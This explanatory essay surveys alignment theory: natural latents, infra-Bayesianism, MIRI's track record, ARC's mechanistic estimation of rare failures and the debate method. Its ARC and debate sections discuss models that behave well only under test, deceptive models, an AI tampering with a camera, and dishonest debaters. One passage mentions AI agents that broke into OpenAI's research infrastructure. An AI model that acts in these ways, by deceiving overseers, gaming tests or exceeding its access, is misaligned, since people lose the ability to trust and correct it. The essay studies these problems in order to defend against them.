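*Redundancy* means that either half alone is enough to work out Λ. In practice some uncertainty remains, so the condition is that H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂) are both at most some small ε, where H is the average remaining uncertainty in bits. The bias in this example is approximately redundant, because 1,000 flips usually reveal it to within about 3 percentage points.

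A latent that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*. Many summaries of the flips meet only one. The complete list of the first 1,000 flips mediates, because someone who has it can learn nothing more about the second half from the first. But it is not redundant, because nobody could reconstruct it from the second half. Which side came up more often is close to redundant, because the two halves nearly always agree, but it does not mediate. Someone who knows only that heads came up more often could still learn from the first half whether to expect 55 percent heads in the second or 95 percent.

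The main theorem is that any latent that mediates determines any latent that is redundant. Suppose the conditions hold exactly, and fix the value of the mediator Λ. Then X₁ and X₂ are independent, but the redundant latent Λ′ is a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone. Two independent quantities can only be certain to agree if neither varies, so Λ′ is fixed too.

Wentworth and Lorell also show that the theorem holds approximately when its conditions do, and they apply this to the coin. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, the second half leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side won the first half. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from coins so close to fair that chance decides the winner. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the bias leaves, on average, at most twice that uncertainty about the winner, or about 0.12 bits. A more careful calculation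 lowers this bound to 0.058.

Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and each uses a latent that mediates between X₁ and X₂. If Alice's latent is also redundant, then by the theorem any such latent Bob uses determines it, so her concept can always be translated from his. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse. Bob can use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent, since each trivially mediates. Alice is guaranteed a translation in both cases only if her latent can be worked out from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition. Only natural latents therefore come with this guarantee.

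The difficult step was finding the two conditions, after which the exact proofs take a few lines. The approximate versions need more bookkeeping, and their error bounds depend on how the observations are grouped. The proven error grows with the number of separate observations, so treating 1,000 rolls of a die as two batches of 500 gives a much better bound than treating them as 1,000 observations. Two people wrote the paper, with support from two charitable funds. Wentworth had been writing since at least 2021 about whether different minds arrive at the same abstractions, so the theorems build on several years of earlier thinking.

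The theorem is still far from applying to a real AI. It assumes that the two minds make the same predictions and divide the world into the same parts, and that Bob's latent explains everything the parts have in common. Many pairs of observations have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if each observation reveals with certainty some feature that they share, and the observations are otherwise independent. Temperature comes close to being such a feature in a gas at equilibrium, because any moderately large region of the gas gives the same reading. Nobody has shown that this is true of harm or honesty. Even where a natural latent exists, researchers still have to work out which words refer to it and where to find it in a neural network.

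### Infra-Bayesianism

A Bayesian learner starts with a list of hypotheses, each of which gives a probability for every possible observation, and shifts its confidence toward those that predict well. The usual guarantees assume that one of the hypotheses is true. An agent in the physical world cannot satisfy that assumption, since an exact description of the world would be far larger than the agent. The world also contains people and programs, which may react to what the agent does.

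Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel (also known as Diffractor), allows hypotheses that describe only part of the world. Instead of one probability distribution, a hypothesis is a set of them, and the agent makes no assumption about which member of the set is correct. The set has to be convex, meaning that it includes every mixture of its members. The agent judges each option by its worst-case expected reward. For a set Ψ and a reward *f*, the rule is:

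E_Ψ[*f*] = the minimum of E_μ[*f*] over all distributions μ in Ψ

Suppose an agent has to bet on a bit, wins 1 if it guesses correctly and 0 otherwise, and knows only that the chance of a 1 lies somewhere between 0.4 and 0.7. Its expected winnings depend on the true chance:

| Bet | If the chance of a 1 is 0.4 | If the chance of a 1 is 0.7 | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always on 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
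| Always on 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Toss a fair coin to decide | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A Bayesian who settled on the middle value of 0.55 would always bet on 1, which guarantees only 0.4. The coin toss guarantees 0.5 whatever the true chance is, and no other way of randomizing guarantees more. This guarantee holds only if the chance of a 1 cannot depend on the result of the toss. An opponent who saw the toss first could set the chance to 0.4 whenever the agent was about to bet on 1 and to 0.7 whenever it was about to bet on 0, which would lower the guarantee to 0.35.

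The worst-case rule is less pessimistic than it may seem, because the agent can consider many hypotheses at once. It might also consider the narrower hypothesis that the chance lies between 0.6 and 0.7. If that hypothesis is true, always betting on 1 guarantees 0.6 a round, so an agent that learns well should come to earn at least about that much, even though the wider hypothesis, which is also true, guarantees only 0.5.

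Learning theorists measure such learning by *regret*, the gap between a benchmark and what an agent earns. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) uses the guaranteed value as the benchmark. With the original hypothesis about the bit, the benchmark for 1,000 rounds is 500, so an agent whose expected winnings are 480 in the worst case has a regret of 20. If total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the average regret per round shrinks toward zero.

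When an agent faces an adversary, researchers usually measure its regret against the best action in hindsight. But for some of these problems, earlier work had proved that this regret must grow exponentially with the length of each episode. Comparing the agent with the guaranteed value instead avoids that impossibility result.

Appel and Kosoy then prove bounds on regret for a very general class of problems. The bounds are not tight, but they are enough to determine when an agent can learn at all, meaning that its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds raised to some power less than one. They also improve on earlier results in two special cases. One is a task with *S* possible states and *A* actions, which the agent attempts in *T* episodes of *H* steps each. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the older bound on total regret was proportional to *H*²(*SAT*²)^(1/3), and the new one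 is proportional to *H*(*S*³*AT*)^(1/2). The bound now grows with the square root of *T* instead of its two-thirds power, so over a million episodes the factor that depends on *T* is 1,000 instead of 10,000.

However, the new bound depends more heavily on the number of states. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it becomes better than the old one once *T* exceeds *S*⁷*A*/*H*⁶. With 100 states, 10 actions and 10 steps per episode, that threshold is about a billion episodes. In the second special case, where rewards depend linearly on the agent's choice, the bound now grows in proportion to the dimension of the hypothesis set instead of the square of that dimension.

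The new idea in infra-Bayesianism was to seek learning guarantees even when a hypothesis describes only part of the world. Earlier work had already used sets of probabilities and worst-case rules. *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists the framework among MIRI's most interesting public work that year and credits it to Kosoy and Appel, who published the regret bounds five years later.

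Less of the later work was routine here than in the other two cases. Appel and Kosoy started from a measure that other theorists had developed for ordinary hypotheses, of how much reward an agent must give up to tell its hypotheses apart. They had to change the notion of distance between hypotheses, because a broad hypothesis can imitate a narrow one but not the reverse. The best existing algorithm didn't carry over either, because it offered no protection against hypotheses that differed too much from the agent's current beliefs, so they replaced its sharp cutoff with a gradual one. For the part that forms predictions, they built an algorithm that imitates a prediction market, an idea close to logical induction.

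The main gap between these theorems and a working agent is computing time. The algorithm for the task with states and actions is not efficient, and Appel and Kosoy leave open whether any efficient algorithm could have regret that grows with the square root of *T*. The theory also takes the reward function as given, but much of the difficulty of alignment is in saying what the reward should be.

This work is part of Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, which tries to build a theory of agents and alignment from provable guarantees about learning. Infra-Bayesianism matters to the agenda because many other questions had seemed out of reach of learning theory. MIRI mentions decision theory, reasoning about oneself, agents that are part of the world they model, and combining probability with logic. A regret bound for tasks with a hundred states is a small part of the agenda.

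### MIRI's record

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is the closest thing to a long test of what a small, able team can do on these problems without AI help. Founded in 2000, it made agent foundations its main focus in 2013. It moved most of its effort to more engineering-heavy projects in 2017, and its priorities since 2023 have been policy and public communication. Agent foundations was therefore its main work for only about four years, although it continued on a smaller scale afterwards. MIRI's budget was also small. It spent $1.65 million in 2015 and a little over $7.4 million in 2020.

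The most thorough outside assessment of MIRI's research came in 2016 from Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making organization. MIRI submitted five results that it considered among its best recent work. Four technical advisers and eight academics took part in the reviews, and a program officer spent about 100 further hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda. The reviewers found most of the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy judged that an intelligent graduate student might produce about as much in one to three years without a supervisor. It gave MIRI $500,000 and decided against a larger grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers.

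There are reasons to discount this verdict. One of the five results was logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up. Only the program officer and one of the four advisers reviewed it, and none of the academics did. A year later, an outstanding machine-learning researcher reviewed the finished work very favorably. Open Philanthropy says in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) that it gave MIRI another $3.75 million over three years largely because of that review. Expert opinion of MIRI changed a lot in a year, so outsiders evidently find it hard to tell whether conceptual research is going well.

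The advisers also agreed that the agenda was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years, and this conclusion has held up better than their other one. Their opinions, on balance, left Open Philanthropy skeptical of the research's value, even after the favorable review of logical induction. Ten years later, developers build all the leading models with deep learning, and none of the three theories plays a visible part in making those models safe.

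MIRI's own judgments are harsher still, but they concern different work. In 2020, Soares wrote that the non-public research MIRI had begun in 2017 had "largely failed". That research sought new foundations for an AI that people could align without relying on the usual methods of machine learning. It was separate from agent foundations, which the same update describes with some enthusiasm. Soares didn't know whether the fault lay with the team, the theory or the difficulty of the subject, but MIRI gave up partly because the work was moving too slowly for the time available.

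In January 2024, MIRI (2024) reported in its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that alignment researchers, "including at MIRI", had made little progress relative to what was needed, and that the field was very unlikely to advance quickly enough to prevent human extinction. According to the update, Soares and MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, believed that people should not attempt technical alignment at their present level of ability and should enhance human intelligence first. The agent foundations team, including Garrabrant, left at the end of June to work independently, according to a MIRI newsletter. That December, MIRI (2024) wrote in its end-of-year update that an extinction-level catastrophe was extremely likely unless governments suspended frontier AI research.

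These are judgments of progress against a deadline. In a poll in the fall of 2023, the median MIRI researcher expected AGI within nine years. A team that produces one deep result every few years is too slow for that schedule, but might be fast enough if AI development stopped. MIRI's record is therefore better evidence about the study-only and older-models settings than about a long halt. It also doesn't show how much further a larger effort would have got, because MIRI kept its agent foundations team the same size in 2021 and 2022 without trying to expand it.

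One reader of the January update argued that the test had hardly begun. The reader guessed that only 10 to 20 people had ever developed an original line of attack on alignment, and that many of them shared the same philosophical starting points. If a field's members share a mistaken assumption, a hard problem can look impossible to all of them, and an outsider may then make progress suddenly. Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré, for example, had many of the key ideas of special relativity but were too committed to the old notions of space and time to take the last step. The development of logical induction partly fits this account, since it went from two incompatible half-solutions to a proof in one day. But this argument could be used to excuse any amount of failure, since two years without progress would look the same as twenty until the idea arrived, and it might never arrive.

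MIRI thinks most alignment researchers work on topics unrelated to the central difficulties, or on versions of the problem that assume those difficulties away. Wentworth has similarly criticized the field for picking easy problems. There is some truth in this, because careers and grants reward visible results, but the criticism can also apply to agent foundations. Logical induction leaves out decisions, the regret bounds leave out where the reward comes from, and the work on natural latents starts by assuming two minds that already agree about what they see. Theorists have to simplify to prove anything, and it is hard to know beforehand whether they have left out the part that matters.

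### Contact with evidence

Critics complain that if agent foundations researchers run no experiments, they may have no way to find out that they have defined the wrong thing.

Altair agrees that the field studies something in the real world, as a science does, but with the methods of mathematics. Altair rejects the conclusion, however, because the agents that matter most are powerful ones that don't exist yet, and building one to experiment on would be far too dangerous. Altair also thinks current models don't display the phenomenon being studied. Above all, Altair believes researchers lack understanding rather than data, since people have spent their lives among agents and already know the mathematics of computation. Chemists, by contrast, needed experiments to choose between the many possible theories of matter that fit everyday experience.

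Altair's precedent is computer science. Alan Turing worked out what computation is in 1936, before anyone had built a general-purpose electronic computer, and researchers developed much of the theory of quantum computing before there were quantum computers. Turing was not doing pure mathematics for its own sake, but an experiment probably would not have helped him. Some experience was still necessary, and Altair doubts that Archimedes could have discovered the theory of computation, since nothing in his life would have pointed him toward the idea of a computing machine.

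A reader from outside the field disputes the precedent in a comment on the essay, arguing that people remember the elegant mathematics that later proved useful and forget the far larger amount that never did. Computation may also be unusual in having such a clean definition, as there are many other intuitive ideas that no one has managed to formalize. The reader adds that researchers do have agents to examine, namely humans and current AI models. If a theory of agents explains nothing about either, it is hard to see why anyone should trust it about the first dangerous AI. How far a real system behaves like an agent is also partly a factual question, and people behave like agents in some respects but not in others.

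Another reader answered that many basic scientific concepts came from thought, including information theory, Turing machines and Einstein's account of simultaneity. Most experiments lead nowhere too, so a high failure rate doesn't count against theory in particular. The critic replied that the successful ideas survived because people later tested them. Both can be right, since thought may be the best way to find a concept and experiments may still be necessary to learn whether it fits.

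Altair's claim about current models has also weakened since 2025. Developers now run AI agents that pursue tasks for hours or days, including the ones that broke into OpenAI's research infrastructure. They may not be agents in the full sense that interests Altair, but a theory of goals ought to explain something about them.

The dispute is easier to judge if we separate the theorem from its application. No experiment could overturn the proof that a mediator determines a redundant latent, but it remains unclear whether the definition captures what people mean by a shared concept. Mathematics can offer some evidence about that. Several definitions of computation from the 1930s looked different but turned out to be equivalent, which persuaded mathematicians that they had found something real. Logical induction has weaker support of the same kind, since ten desirable properties follow from a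 criterion that nobody designed to produce them. The uniqueness theorem for natural latents is another example.

Such evidence cannot show that a trained network resembles the theory, but researchers could check this for natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell expect many different minds to settle on natural latents where they exist, because a natural latent is the smallest summary that accounts for everything two observations have in common. They point out that separately trained networks already seem to develop similar internal representations. One test would be to train several networks to make predictions in a setting where a natural latent provably exists, then look for the latent inside each one. If the networks predicted well without containing it, the theorem would still be true but would be a poor guide to how AI systems think.

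## Mathematical guarantees: predicting networks and judging debates

Agent foundations begins with an ideal reasoner and leaves open how closely trained networks resemble it. Other theorists try to prove things about trained systems themselves. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to calculate a network's behavior from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, without relying on test runs. Researchers who work on debate want to prove that a weak judge can trust the outcome of an argument between two stronger AI systems.

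Researchers in both programs have had to find a problem precise enough to hand to someone else. ARC did so for part of its program in 2025, so its record is an example of what happens when work limited by insight can be divided among more people.

### Failures too rare to sample

Developers usually estimate how often a model fails by running it on many inputs and counting the failures. This doesn't work if the failures are very rare in testing but become common later. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Testers would have to imitate 2032 convincingly to catch it.

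Knowing how a network works can make rare failures much easier to estimate. Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues (2025), in *Competing with sampling*, imagine a detector that flags an output as catastrophic only if three conditions hold. Each condition holds once in a million runs, and we know from analyzing the network that they are independent, so the chance of a catastrophe is one in 10¹⁸. Estimating this chance by running the network would take about 10¹⁸ samples, but about three million are enough to estimate the probability of each condition separately.

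ARC hopes to use such estimates during training. Developers would estimate the probability that the model does something catastrophic and adjust the weights until that probability was acceptably small, even if nobody had ever seen the model behave that way.

### From one neuron to a network

An artificial neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight and adds up the results. In a common design, it then outputs the total if it is positive and zero if it is not, which engineers call rectification. Take a neuron with weights 3 and 4, whose inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂ are independent and follow the standard Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. The total 3*x*₁ + 4*x*₂ is then also Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance 9 + 16 = 25, so its standard deviation is 5. A rectified Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ has an average of σ/√(2π), so the neuron's average output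 is:

E[max(0, 3*x*₁ + 4*x*₂)] = 5/√(2π) ≈ 1.99

This calculation needs no samples. The neuron's output has a standard deviation of about 2.92, so someone who averaged 10,000 samples would typically be off by 2.92/√10,000, or about 0.03. Each further decimal place of accuracy would take 100 times as many samples.

Later layers are harder to predict because their inputs depend on one another. Suppose the first layer also has a neuron with weights −3 and −4. Its output also averages 1.99, and both outputs have a variance of 8.52. A neuron in the next layer subtracts one output from the other and rectifies the result. Treating the two outputs as independent Gaussians gives a variance of 17.0 for the difference and a predicted average of 1.65. The correct average is 1.99, because the two first-layer neurons are never active at the same time, which gives them a covariance of −3.98 and raises the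 variance of the difference to 25.

Covariances are not always enough. If the next neuron adds the two outputs instead, the total is the absolute value of 3*x*₁ + 4*x*₂, which is never negative, so rectification leaves its average at 3.99. Assuming a Gaussian with the same mean and variance would give a prediction of 4.12, because a Gaussian is sometimes negative and rectification turns those values into zeros.

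*Cumulants* are numbers that describe a distribution. First-order cumulants are the means, second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances, and higher-order cumulants measure how far the distribution departs from a Gaussian. *Cumulant propagation* starts with the cumulants of a network's inputs, uses them to estimate those of the first layer's outputs, and continues layer by layer to the end of the network. Researchers choose the highest order to track, and a higher limit usually gives better estimates in wide networks but takes much more computation.

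Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, applied this method to randomly weighted multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), a simple type of network. Sampling takes time proportional to *n*²/ε², where *n* is the number of neurons in each layer and ε is the target error. Wu and colleagues proved that their best algorithm takes time proportional to *n*/ε², making it about *n* times faster. The theorem holds for sufficiently wide networks of a fixed depth when the target error is small enough, and it covers only neurons whose response is a polynomial. They believe they could extend it to other responses, including rectification.

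The experiments used networks that do have rectification, with layers of up to 256 neurons. At 256 neurons per layer, matching the best algorithms would have taken about 1,000 times as much sampling in networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as much in networks with four. With eight hidden layers, the algorithms did worse than sampling once they tracked fourth-order cumulants.

The advantage was larger for rare events. In one test on a network with four hidden layers, the algorithm used about as much computing as drawing 5,695 samples. For events rarer than about one in 5,695, guessing a probability of zero is more accurate than estimating it from that many samples. The algorithm's typical error was under 30 percent for events with a probability of about one in 570,000, and it beat every alternative until the probability fell to nearly one in 57 million.

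Finding the algorithm took some insight, even though the problem was precise. In the simplest version of cumulant propagation, the error does not shrink as the network gets wider, because a neuron's covariance with itself is much larger than its covariance with other neurons. Wu and colleagues discovered this through a mathematical analysis of the errors, which led them to two corrections. When they removed the corrections in an experiment, the method did worse than sampling in wide networks.

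### The matching sampling principle

ARC conjectures that something similar is possible for every network. According to its *matching sampling principle*, an algorithm that has a good enough explanation of a network can reason from the network's structure and do at least as well as sampling, using about the same amount of computation.

Neyman and colleagues make most of this precise. Let *M*_θ(*c*, *x*) be the output of a network with weights θ, where *x* is a random input and *c* is a "context" that determines which question someone is asking about the network. An estimator *G* receives the weights, the context, a target error ε and an explanation π, which may be no longer than a fixed multiple of the weights. It may take about as long as 1/ε² runs of the network, and its estimates have to satisfy:

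E_c[(*G*(θ, π, *c*, ε) − E_x[*M*_θ(*c*, *x*)])²] ≤ ε² × E_c[Var_x[*M*_θ(*c*, *x*)]]

The right-hand side is the expected squared error from averaging 1/ε² samples. If ε is 0.01, for example, the estimator has the time needed for 10,000 runs and must be as accurate as the average of 10,000 samples. The context prevents the explanation from simply stating the answer, which it could do if there were only one question. The explanation is too short to hold the answers to every question that might come up.

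The estimator also has to be *mechanistic*, a term that ARC has not managed to define. Roughly, it must never assume that the cases it hasn't checked resemble the ones it has. Suppose a network takes *n* bits as input, a rough argument suggests that its average output is 0, and the estimator has checked 100 inputs, all of which gave 1. Sampling would put the average at about 1. A mechanistic estimator would return 100/2ⁿ, which counts the 100 known cases and leaves the estimate for the others at 0. It could return 1 only if the explanation gave a reason for the pattern. This approach would be odd for most objects, but it is sensible for a model that may have learned to behave well in tests.

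ARC's confidence in the conjecture comes from the *no-coincidence principle*, the idea that if something would be an extraordinary coincidence, there is a structural reason for it. The name comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who, ARC notes, has asked why mathematicians sometimes believe unproved statements. Suppose we estimate from a rough argument that a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 half the time, but it actually does so 49 percent of the time, a difference that about 10,000 samples would reveal. One possible reason is that parts of the circuit are correlated because they share inputs, and an explanation could include this fact. Or perhaps only ten of the bits matter, and by chance 49 percent of their 1,024 combinations give a 1. In that case, the 49 percent itself doesn't need explaining. The explanation only has to list the ten bits, because the estimator can then check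 all 1,024 combinations.

An explanation is useful only if someone can find it. ARC therefore has a second version of the principle, in which an "explaining" algorithm tracks the network's training and builds the explanation in about the time that training takes. If this is possible, developers could train a new model and explain it for roughly twice the cost of training alone.

### How the work became divisible

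ARC had been looking for mechanistic estimates for several years before 2025, but it had no standard for judging whether one was good enough. The matching sampling principle supplied that standard. It also produced a long list of separate problems, because for each type of network or computation, someone can look for an estimator and check whether it does as well as sampling.

ARC then got results fairly quickly. In 2025, it found estimators for several simpler problems, such as the chance that a random logical formula is true. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes the general method behind these estimators. The proof for random MLPs was a sketch in 2025 and complete by May 2026.

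In June 2026, the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by one of its researchers, called this type of work "extremely parallelizable". ARC could ask one academic to extend the MLP result to transformers, the design behind language models, and another to study abstract computers or a system from condensed matter physics. Each would need to know their own subject well but wouldn't need to share ARC's ideas about alignment. Ten times as many mathematicians would therefore finish this part of the program considerably sooner, though this probably wasn't true before ARC stated the principle.

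In 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) turned one of its research problems into a public contest. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* invited anyone to submit an algorithm that estimates the average outputs of random MLPs from their weights, and explained that people could now make progress on some of ARC's core problems by improving a well-defined score. AIcrowd, which runs the contest with ARC, ranks entries mainly by squared error within a fixed computing budget. The two main phases offered $150,000 in prizes.

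The contest attracted work that a large group can share. One contestant's digest, *A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), covers 67 discussion topics and describes an entry built largely from parts that other teams had published. ARC encouraged contestants to use language models, though, so the contest doesn't show how fast people would have worked without them.

The challenge also shows how a score can direct effort to the wrong place. The first phase used networks with 32 layers, and the best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). Better ways of sampling won't help with a model that behaves well only when people test it. The organizers then switched to wider networks with 16 layers to give cumulant methods a better chance. One team had found a way to handle fourth-order cumulants with less computation,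 which, according to the digest, reduced the error in the 32nd layer by 77 percent compared with ARC's third-order method. But its error was still about eight times that of a carefully designed form of sampling. These results suggest that ARC's existing methods are far from handling deep networks, but they don't refute the matching sampling principle, since a better mechanistic method may exist.

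A precise conjecture can also turn out to be false. ARC had hoped to prove a stronger claim, that some mechanistic estimator always does strictly better than sampling. Here "strictly better" meant having a finite "cumulative squared error", which sampling does not have. This would amount to a logarithmic speedup. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reports that the stronger claim holds for several kinds of problem but not in general, since an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample. The counterexample does not refute the original principle, which says only that mechanistic estimators can match sampling.

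Other parts of the program are taking longer to divide into separate problems. The principle assumes a known distribution of inputs, but nobody can write down a formula for what people will type into a chatbot. ARC therefore proposes to learn about the inputs from samples while still analyzing the network mechanistically. It treats the two differently because training may have shaped the network to look good to its developers, while the inputs normally haven't been shaped that way. According to the June account, within a few months this went from a problem ARC didn't know how to approach to a series of bounded technical questions. ARC can't yet give those questions to outsiders because they require too much background knowledge.

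### What is still missing

ARC's proofs mostly concern untrained networks with random weights. Training gives a network structure that makes it behave very differently from a random one, and ARC has no general way to find that structure or describe it to an estimator. The June account says that ARC doesn't fully understand any nontrivial problem of this type, and that continued failure would be a serious warning sign.

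The best current guess is that an explanation should be a compressed description of the network. For AlphaZero, which learned to play board games by playing against itself, the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and the random numbers it used are in principle enough to reconstruct the whole network, but only by repeating the training. A useful explanation might therefore consist of several programs that produce the same network, each longer but faster than the one before. Researchers have not yet turned this promising idea into a method.

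Researchers cannot yet explain even some very small networks. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) presents a collection of trained models with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, or adjustable numbers. The largest that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. ARC put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 and failed. Researchers lack a good enough idea of what an explanation of a trained network looks like. They have enough data and computing power, since they can run a network of that size as often as they like.

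Analyzing only the finished network may not work. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient analysis of its code reveals anything beyond how it responds to inputs. If training could scramble a network's plans in the same way, nobody could recover them from the weights afterwards. ARC therefore wants to record the network's structure as training creates it.

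ARC also hopes to detect when a model gets a good result for the wrong reason. Suppose an AI guards a diamond and its owner checks on the diamond through a camera. The picture looks the same whether the diamond is safe or someone has tampered with the camera. If researchers could explain why the picture usually shows a diamond, they might be able to flag cases where it shows one for a different reason. ARC calls this mechanistic anomaly detection. Nobody has managed to state it as a well-defined conjecture, and ARC has mostly set it aside, so the work can't yet be divided among more researchers.

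Finally, to align a model, ARC's calculation needs a mathematical function that scores the model's outputs or their consequences, and no concise set of rules captures what people value. On hard questions, the AI could defer to what its user would later conclude. But then it could get a high score by influencing the user's opinions instead of making the world better, and the function would have to distinguish the two. The June account calls specifying this function the most neglected part of the program. Few people have the understanding it requires of both ARC's methods and the rest of alignment research.

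### The program's chances

Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, returned as its executive director in 2026. That August, he estimated that ARC had about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes the labor of ARC's researchers obsolete.

The estimate rests mainly on two bets. The first is that everything a computer does has a good explanation, which Christiano thinks is very likely. The second, riskier bet is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behavior. Mathematicians have usually managed to explain the patterns they discovered by hand. Training discovers far more complicated patterns automatically, and ARC hopes that a similar automatic search can find the explanations. Christiano gives this less than an even chance.

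Christiano describes ARC's approach as a backup plan in case existing alignment methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and puts the chance of that at 20 to 30 percent. Christiano expects the next few years of ARC's work to reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent in relative terms, for example from 20 percent to 19.6 percent. If the program is going to fail, there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

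These estimates come from Christiano, who leads the program. They assume a good deal of AI assistance and depend on a deadline. If AI development halted and people continued ARC's work unaided, they would lose the assistance but no longer face the deadline, and the estimates don't show which change would matter more. They could still work on most of ARC's current problems, because these involve random networks and tiny trained ones instead of the newest models.

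David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, left very skeptical of the larger plan. Matolcsi's main objection was that some of a network's behavior has no explanation inside the network. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the world, and the network contains only the resulting association. ARC would have to accept such facts without explaining them. But if it accepted too many, it might also accept without explanation that "the model behaves nicely when asked to", which is how a deceptive model would make itself appear.

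Another objection concerned how to divide up the effort of explaining a network. A model might know that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without knowing that gravity causes both. An algorithm looking for the best explanation might spend its time rediscovering Newton's theory and never reach the part of the network that plans to deceive people. An algorithm told to explain only what the model understands would need a way to define that, and Matolcsi doubted that there was a sensible one.

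Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC's plan had changed. ARC now expects to explain everything in a purely computational system. For example, in 2025 it might have accepted without explanation that a queen in chess is worth about nine pawns, but now it would want to calculate from the rules and the players' programs how much losing a queen reduces the chance of winning. Only facts about the outside world, such as Obama's name, can remain unexplained, and ARC would prefer the simplest set of facts that accounts for the model's performance. "The model always behaves nicely" would not qualify, because it is about as complicated as the model it describes.

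ARC has also dropped the idea of choosing which behaviors to explain. It now wants a single explanation, about as large as the network, that covers all the structure the network has learned. The estimator would work out remaining details when someone asks about them and get more accurate with more computing time. But ARC still has to decide which facts about the outside world to learn, so part of the objection remains.

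Matolcsi also worried about explanations that appeal to goals. People expect to find food in a shop because the staff are competent and want to stock the shelves. Similarly, if an AI builds a second AI to guard the diamond, the explanation for why the camera shows a diamond would be that the second AI is competent and wants the camera to show one. But this explanation would be just as true if the second AI planned to tamper with the camera. Christiano agreed that ARC could not guarantee the alignment of AI systems that an aligned AI builds.

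The replies make the plan clearer but also more ambitious. As Christiano acknowledges, much of the difficulty now lies in the earlier step of explaining a trained network in a purely computational setting. Matolcsi thanked Christiano but no longer followed the work closely enough to respond, so it is unclear whether the new plan would have persuaded them. A full explanation of the 432-parameter model would be stronger evidence than further argument, and the failure so far to find one supports Matolcsi's doubts more than Christiano's hopes.

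### Debate and the weak judge

ARC is trying to predict what a model will do, while debate is meant to help people judge what a model tells them. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems argue in turn before a human judge, and developers train each to win. If exposing a lie is easier than defending one, honesty is the best strategy, and the judge can trust the winner even on questions they couldn't have answered alone.

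Irving and colleagues supported this with an analogy to complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. They modeled the judge as an efficient algorithm. A judge who hears from only one system can settle problems in the class NP, where a correct "yes" answer comes with a proof that is quick to check. With two perfect debaters, the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, no matter how long it takes. Theorists believe PSPACE includes much harder problems than NP does.

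For example, suppose a board game always lasts 40 moves, with 30 legal choices for each move. To find out whether White can force a win, a judge would have to consider about 10⁵⁹ possible games. In a debate, the debater who says that White can win plays White, and the opponent plays Black. If White can force a win, a perfect player will win whatever Black does, so the judge only has to watch one 40-move game and see who won.

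The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly, which might take far more computation than any real system has. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras reduced this requirement in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). In their version, the honest debater can win with a reasonable amount of computation, even against a dishonest debater with vastly more. The result applies to questions that someone could answer by following a manageable number of steps, some of which can rely on human judgment. The judge needs to check only a few of the steps.

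### Arguments with a hidden flaw

In 2020, Beth Barnes and Christiano described the *obfuscated arguments* problem, which had come up in experiments with human debaters. A dishonest debater can make a long argument that contains a mistake without knowing where the mistake is. The honest debater may know the conclusion is false but be equally unable to find the mistake.

For example, suppose a 600-digit number is the product of two secret primes of about 300 digits each. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, and therefore has no factor between 2 and its square root. The debater splits this range in half and claims that neither half contains a factor. The honest debater can quickly show that the number isn't prime, because fast tests can do this without finding a factor. One of the two claims must therefore be false. But to win by following the argument down to its mistake, the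 honest debater would have to choose the half that contains a factor about 1,000 times in a row, which amounts to factoring the number. No known method for ordinary computers can do that in a reasonable time.

In this case, the judge could run the fast test. There may be no such test for a question about a complicated plan or a scientific theory, and the honest debater can then say only that there must be a mistake somewhere. The judge can't reject every long argument because of this complaint, since an honest debater may also need a long argument to defend a true conclusion.

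Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a partial solution in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One system, the *prover*, breaks a claim into smaller claims, and another, the *estimator*, gives each one a probability. The prover can then dispute a probability as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim until it reaches something a person can judge.

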